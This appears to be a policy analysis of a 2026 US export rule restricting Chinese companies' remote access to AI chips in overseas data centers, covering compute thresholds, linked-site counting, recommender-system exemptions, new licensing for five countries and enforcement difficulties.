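The requirement also covers later changes of use. For example, a Thai data center might import 2,000 H200s to serve local banks, then agree a year later to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. The exporter did nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect this, but the data center's owner or operator needs a license for the new use, even if another company imported the chips. The regulations treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, which can need a license just as a shipment can.

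BIS described the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", which is fair. Since 2023 a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary has needed a license to buy AI chips, but it could rent the same chips from a local data center without one.

BIS still treats renting more leniently than buying. It reviews applications under the new rule case by case, whereas its January 2026 policy for H200-class chips set a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China, according to the Federal Register. The difference makes some sense because a data center can cut off a tenant, but a seller cannot take back chips. Case-by-case review also gives officials a great deal of discretion, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on how BIS decides the first applications.

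The rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it apparently does not cover chips that stay in the United States. This is a large gap, because a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data center in Virginia without anyone needing this license. American investigators can at least demand the data center's records, but the 2024 proposal to make cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers would have covered such a company directly.

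### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

One H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them come to 11,984,824 and 758 come to 12,000,656, just over the limit. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12,000,000 TPP is

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

At 40 percent utilization this becomes 3 × 10^17, and the time to reach the European Union's threshold is

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 386 days.

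Reaching 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take about four months.

Fewer of the newer chips are enough to reach the limit:

| Chip | TPP | Fewest chips above the limit | Time to 10^25 FLOP (16-bit) | Time to 10^26 FLOP (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 1.1 years | 10.6 years |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.1 years | 10.6 years |
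| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 201 | 1.6 years | 15.8 years |

The limit of twelve million equals the computing power of exactly 200 B300s, which may be a coincidence. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so a data center can supply a Chinese customer with at most two racks without exceeding the limit.

The B300s take longer to finish the same 16-bit run because their high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic. A customer who trains in 16 bits therefore gets a third less computing power by buying up to the limit in B300s than in H200s. If developers learn to train mainly in 4 bits, the B300s would be faster. At 40 percent utilization, 201 B300s would perform 10^25 4-bit operations in about three months, half the time that 758 H200s would need in 8-bit arithmetic, the lowest precision they accelerate.

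BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from using overseas data centers to train or run advanced models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation. The limit is well below the computing power needed to train most such models. Some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, but a single data center below the limit still couldn't train most of them unless they took far less than that.

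The margin is much smaller for running finished models. A model like DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP to generate one token. At only 10 percent utilization, 758 H200s could generate a million tokens a second, enough to run 20,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each, which would be very useful to a group of hackers. A lower limit would make this harder, but it would also cover many small commercial customers, and BIS has few people to process their license applications.

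The known rentals far exceeded the limit. The Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia total nearly eight times the limit, and those that Tencent used in Japan total about 46 times. A company could in theory match Tencent's total by renting just under 12,000,000 TPP from each of 47 unconnected data centers. This would work almost as well as one large site for answering users' requests or running many small experiments, but poorly for training a single large model, because the sites would have to exchange data over the ordinary internet. The limit is therefore better at preventing one big rented cluster than at capping the total computing power a Chinese company rents.

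The rule also apparently doesn't cover weaker chips outside codes 3A090 and 4A090. Nvidia's H20 is below the October 2023 thresholds, so an overseas data center might be able to offer Chinese customers any number of H20s without a license under this rule.

### Three data centers joined by fiber

An operator could try to stay below the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. To prevent this, the limit applies to the total computing power supplied by "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

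Suppose an operator has three data centers in different parts of Malaysia, connected by optical fiber, with 1,000 H200s in each. A Chinese company rents 300 chips at each site, or 900 in total. The table applies the counting methods of four US rules to this operator, ignoring which countries each rule covered.

| Rule | What it would count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer definition, 2022 | Each site's 64-bit speed: 67 petaflops | Below the limit of 100 |
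| Cluster threshold, 2023 | Each site's speed: about 10^18 FLOP/s | 1 percent of the 10^20 threshold |
| Country allocation, 2025 | All 3,000 chips: 47.5 million TPP | 6 percent of Malaysia's allocation |
| Remote access limit, 2026, if the sites are linked | The 900 rented chips: 14.2 million TPP | Above the limit of 12 million |
| Remote access limit, 2026, if they are not | 300 rented chips per site: 4.7 million TPP | Below the limit |

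The supercomputer definition counted processors in one location, so linking the sites by fiber made no difference. Whether each site met the definition is less certain in 32-bit arithmetic, because if Nvidia's TF32 format counts, each would reach about 495 petaflops, well above the limit of 200. The 2023 threshold also applied to single data centers, though the whole operation would have reached only 3 percent of it. The 2025 allocation would have counted every chip the operator imported under an ordinary license, regardless of who used it or whether the sites were connected.

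The new rule is the only one of the four in which both the customer's nationality and the network between the sites affect the total. This fits its purpose, since the government is trying to limit what Chinese developers can use, not what other customers, such as Malaysian hospitals, rent. But it makes the total much harder to establish, because regulators have to know who is using which chips, whereas they can check an allocation against shipping records.

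"Linked" is also hard to define. Cloud companies routinely connect their data centers so that one can take over when another fails. Many of these connections would be far too slow to train a large model across the sites, but the definition has no minimum speed like the 100 gigabits per second in Biden's executive order. It combines several features, though, so a company that copies data between sites for backup but never moves work between them may be able to argue that it does not run them as a unified whole.

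Shared equipment raises a similar difficulty. In many clouds, customers draw on a common pool of chips, and a Chinese customer might use 200 in the morning and 900 at night. TPP measures speed, so the limit doesn't specify a period over which to measure use. An operator needs to know whether to count the customer's average use, its highest use or the most it could have used. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

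It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to compute supplied to "companies" and in another to compute supplied to "an entity". If three unrelated Chinese firms each rent 300 H200s in one building, each is well below the limit, but their total is above it. A combined limit would be simpler to police, because a customer could not evade it by dividing its order among shell companies. But a large cloud region could then exceed the limit by serving a few dozen ordinary Chinese businesses. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up compute as key issues for industry to raise in comments.

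### Recommendation systems

The limit does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows each visitor. BIS reasoned that these "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption matters to Chinese online retailers and social media companies, which need a lot of computing power close to their customers abroad. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that they must use the exempt capacity only for recommender systems and meet reporting requirements.

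Exclusive use is difficult to verify. The same chips can recommend videos in the evening, when many people are watching, and train a language model overnight. Large recommendation models are increasingly designed like language models, so an inspector who looked only at power use and network traffic might struggle to tell which was running. A data center could keep records of which programs its customers run, but many customers rent whole servers so that nobody else can see what they are running. BIS probably needed some exemption, because without one it would have restricted a lot of harmless shopping traffic. But a company with both a shopping app and an AI laboratory could claim that extra capacity for the laboratory was for the app.

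### Existing suppliers and earlier rentals

Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from November 19, 2026, to get a license if they want to continue. They must have the license by February 17, 2027, or they will "face future export restrictions". Even an operator that applies promptly therefore depends on how fast BIS decides.

This threat is practical because a cloud company that can't buy the next generation of Nvidia chips will soon lose customers, whereas BIS cannot easily remove chips from a building in Osaka. The deadline may therefore work best against large operators that plan to expand. It has less force against a company set up to serve one Chinese tenant, because the company's owners may be content to earn what they can from the chips they have.

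The legality of rentals before November 2026 is more contentious. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". An operator that only rented out computing power can point to BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014, and it would be unfair to punish a company for relying on them. Those opinions are much less help to anyone who sold or leased chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, since that already needed a license. Some arrangements fall between the two. For example, a contract may be called a cloud service even though the customer pays for an entire cluster in advance, controls everything that runs on it, and so has nearly everything an owner would have.

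### Licenses for five more countries

The rule's second main part requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Unlike the data center limit, it has no minimum quantity, and it applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS said these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

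Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there must apply for one. The American company still needs a license if it will supply Chinese customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

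All five countries were in the middle group under the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have allocated each of them about 50,000 H100s over three years. They now have no published ceiling. The change could help a government that hopes to attract very large data centers, particularly if American companies build them. But it probably hurts a local company that wants to buy a few hundred chips, because the Diffusion Rule would have let it import up to 1,700 H100s a year under an exemption.

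Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for not setting out the evidence against each country. It also questions how much licenses will reduce diversion compared with better enforcement of existing rules. The first criticism is convincing. It is easy to see why Singapore and Malaysia are on the list, given the Megaspeed investigation and the mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese customs records. But the best-known case in Indonesia involved a rental that broke no rule at the time, and the new data center limit covers such rentals anyway. There is even less public evidence against Brazil. Japan is not on the list, although Tencent rented chips there, which suggests that BIS was mainly concerned with physical smuggling.

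Licensing has one advantage over investigating cases afterward, because officials can ask, before any servers leave the factory, why a new company wants $2 billion worth of them. Asking this would have been useful in several of the smuggling cases, but it helps only if someone at BIS checks the answer.

The rule also affects chip designers in these countries. Since January 2025, factories that make or package advanced chips have had to presume that a chip belongs to the most tightly controlled class unless they have acceptable evidence that it doesn't. To increase oversight of companies that have chips made in third countries, BIS has now removed some ways to overcome that presumption for designers that are based in places that need a license for AI chips, or whose owners are. A Singaporean firm designing an advanced chip for an ordinary industrial use may therefore have more trouble getting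 it made.

### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS has now removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the worldwide license requirement for AI chips, several license exceptions and the classification for AI model weights. This formally ended the country allocations and the control on exporting closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

BIS restored the earlier license requirements for countries under an arms embargo and those on its national security and missile technology lists. It kept two useful parts of the old rule. Chips that companies are assembling or testing remain exempt, so manufacturers don't need a license at each stage of production, and US law still applies to foreign-made AI chips worldwide.

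The new rule removes the need to calculate how much of a country's allocation remains, but an exporter selling to a data center now has to learn much more about that data center's customers.

### Tracing customers and enforcing the limit

BIS expects data center operators, chip exporters and foreign factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This takes minutes for a famous company but is much harder for a start-up whose founders moved from Shenzhen to Singapore, whose holding company is in the Cayman Islands and whose investors include a fund with Chinese partners. The license requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Minority Chinese investors alone do not bring the start-up under the limit, but a careful data center operator would still have to find out who controls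 it.

Intermediaries complicate this further, because a data center may know its tenant but not the tenant's customers. If a Thai software company rents 1,000 H200s and sells access to an AI model running on them, some of its users may be Chinese businesses. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and it is debatable whether a business that sends questions to someone else's model has such access. A literal reading would require providers to trace the ownership of thousands of corporate users. Counting only customers who can choose what the chips run would be more sensible, because only they could train a model.

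Violations will often leave little physical evidence. A cluster of 758 H200s draws about one megawatt, far too little for satellites to spot reliably, and three racks of B300s draw less than half as much. Even an inspector who visited the right building would see only the chips, since a rented server looks the same whether its user is in Bangkok or Beijing. Investigators would need contracts, payment records and logs, most of which are in other countries.

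BIS had too few people to check buyers even before the new rule. Its staff must now also judge license applications for five more countries, review existing rentals within 90 days and follow changes of use that may occur years after a sale. The agency may also have to interpret a text it did not draft, as it credited the drafting to the National Security Council and the Treasury Department. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

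The administration seems to be counting on other governments to help enforce the limit. Commerce said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing for those countries in the US export control system, or add individual companies to the Entity List. These threats could achieve more than a few extra US inspectors, since governments such as Singapore's or Malaysia's can demand records from companies operating there. They could also cause resentment in countries whose laws do not forbid renting chips to Chinese companies.

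John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule and said it would close loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule would close them for large overseas rentals if data centers comply, but Chinese companies could still use chips in the United States or spread small rentals among many providers.

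### Singapore, China and China's own controls

Singapore's government responded on November 16 by calling the country a "trusted international business hub" and saying it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, as Ang reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). It was also discussing the details with US authorities. The statement was careful because Singapore wants to keep receiving chips but has never agreed to enforce American export controls as such. Experts interviewed by the broadcaster CNA warned of damage to the affected countries' reputations and to Southeast Asia's AI ambitions. The headline of CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) also mentions an opportunity to strengthen regulation. A government that could show reliable records of who owns and uses its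 chips would have a good case for asking to leave the list.

China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, but did not specify any. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the same day that China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, according to EconoTimes. Beijing's position is somewhat awkward because it had spent much of 2026 limiting its companies' purchases of Nvidia chips at home, which gave them a stronger reason to rent computing power abroad.

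A month earlier, on October 16, China had proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used to build computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign company could therefore keep querying a model in China, while a Chinese developer might need permission to install that model in a foreign data center. The American rule restricts remote use because the government wants to deny Chinese companies computing power. China mainly wants to keep technical knowledge from leaving, and a customer who receives only a model's answers learns relatively little about how to build one. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's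 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.
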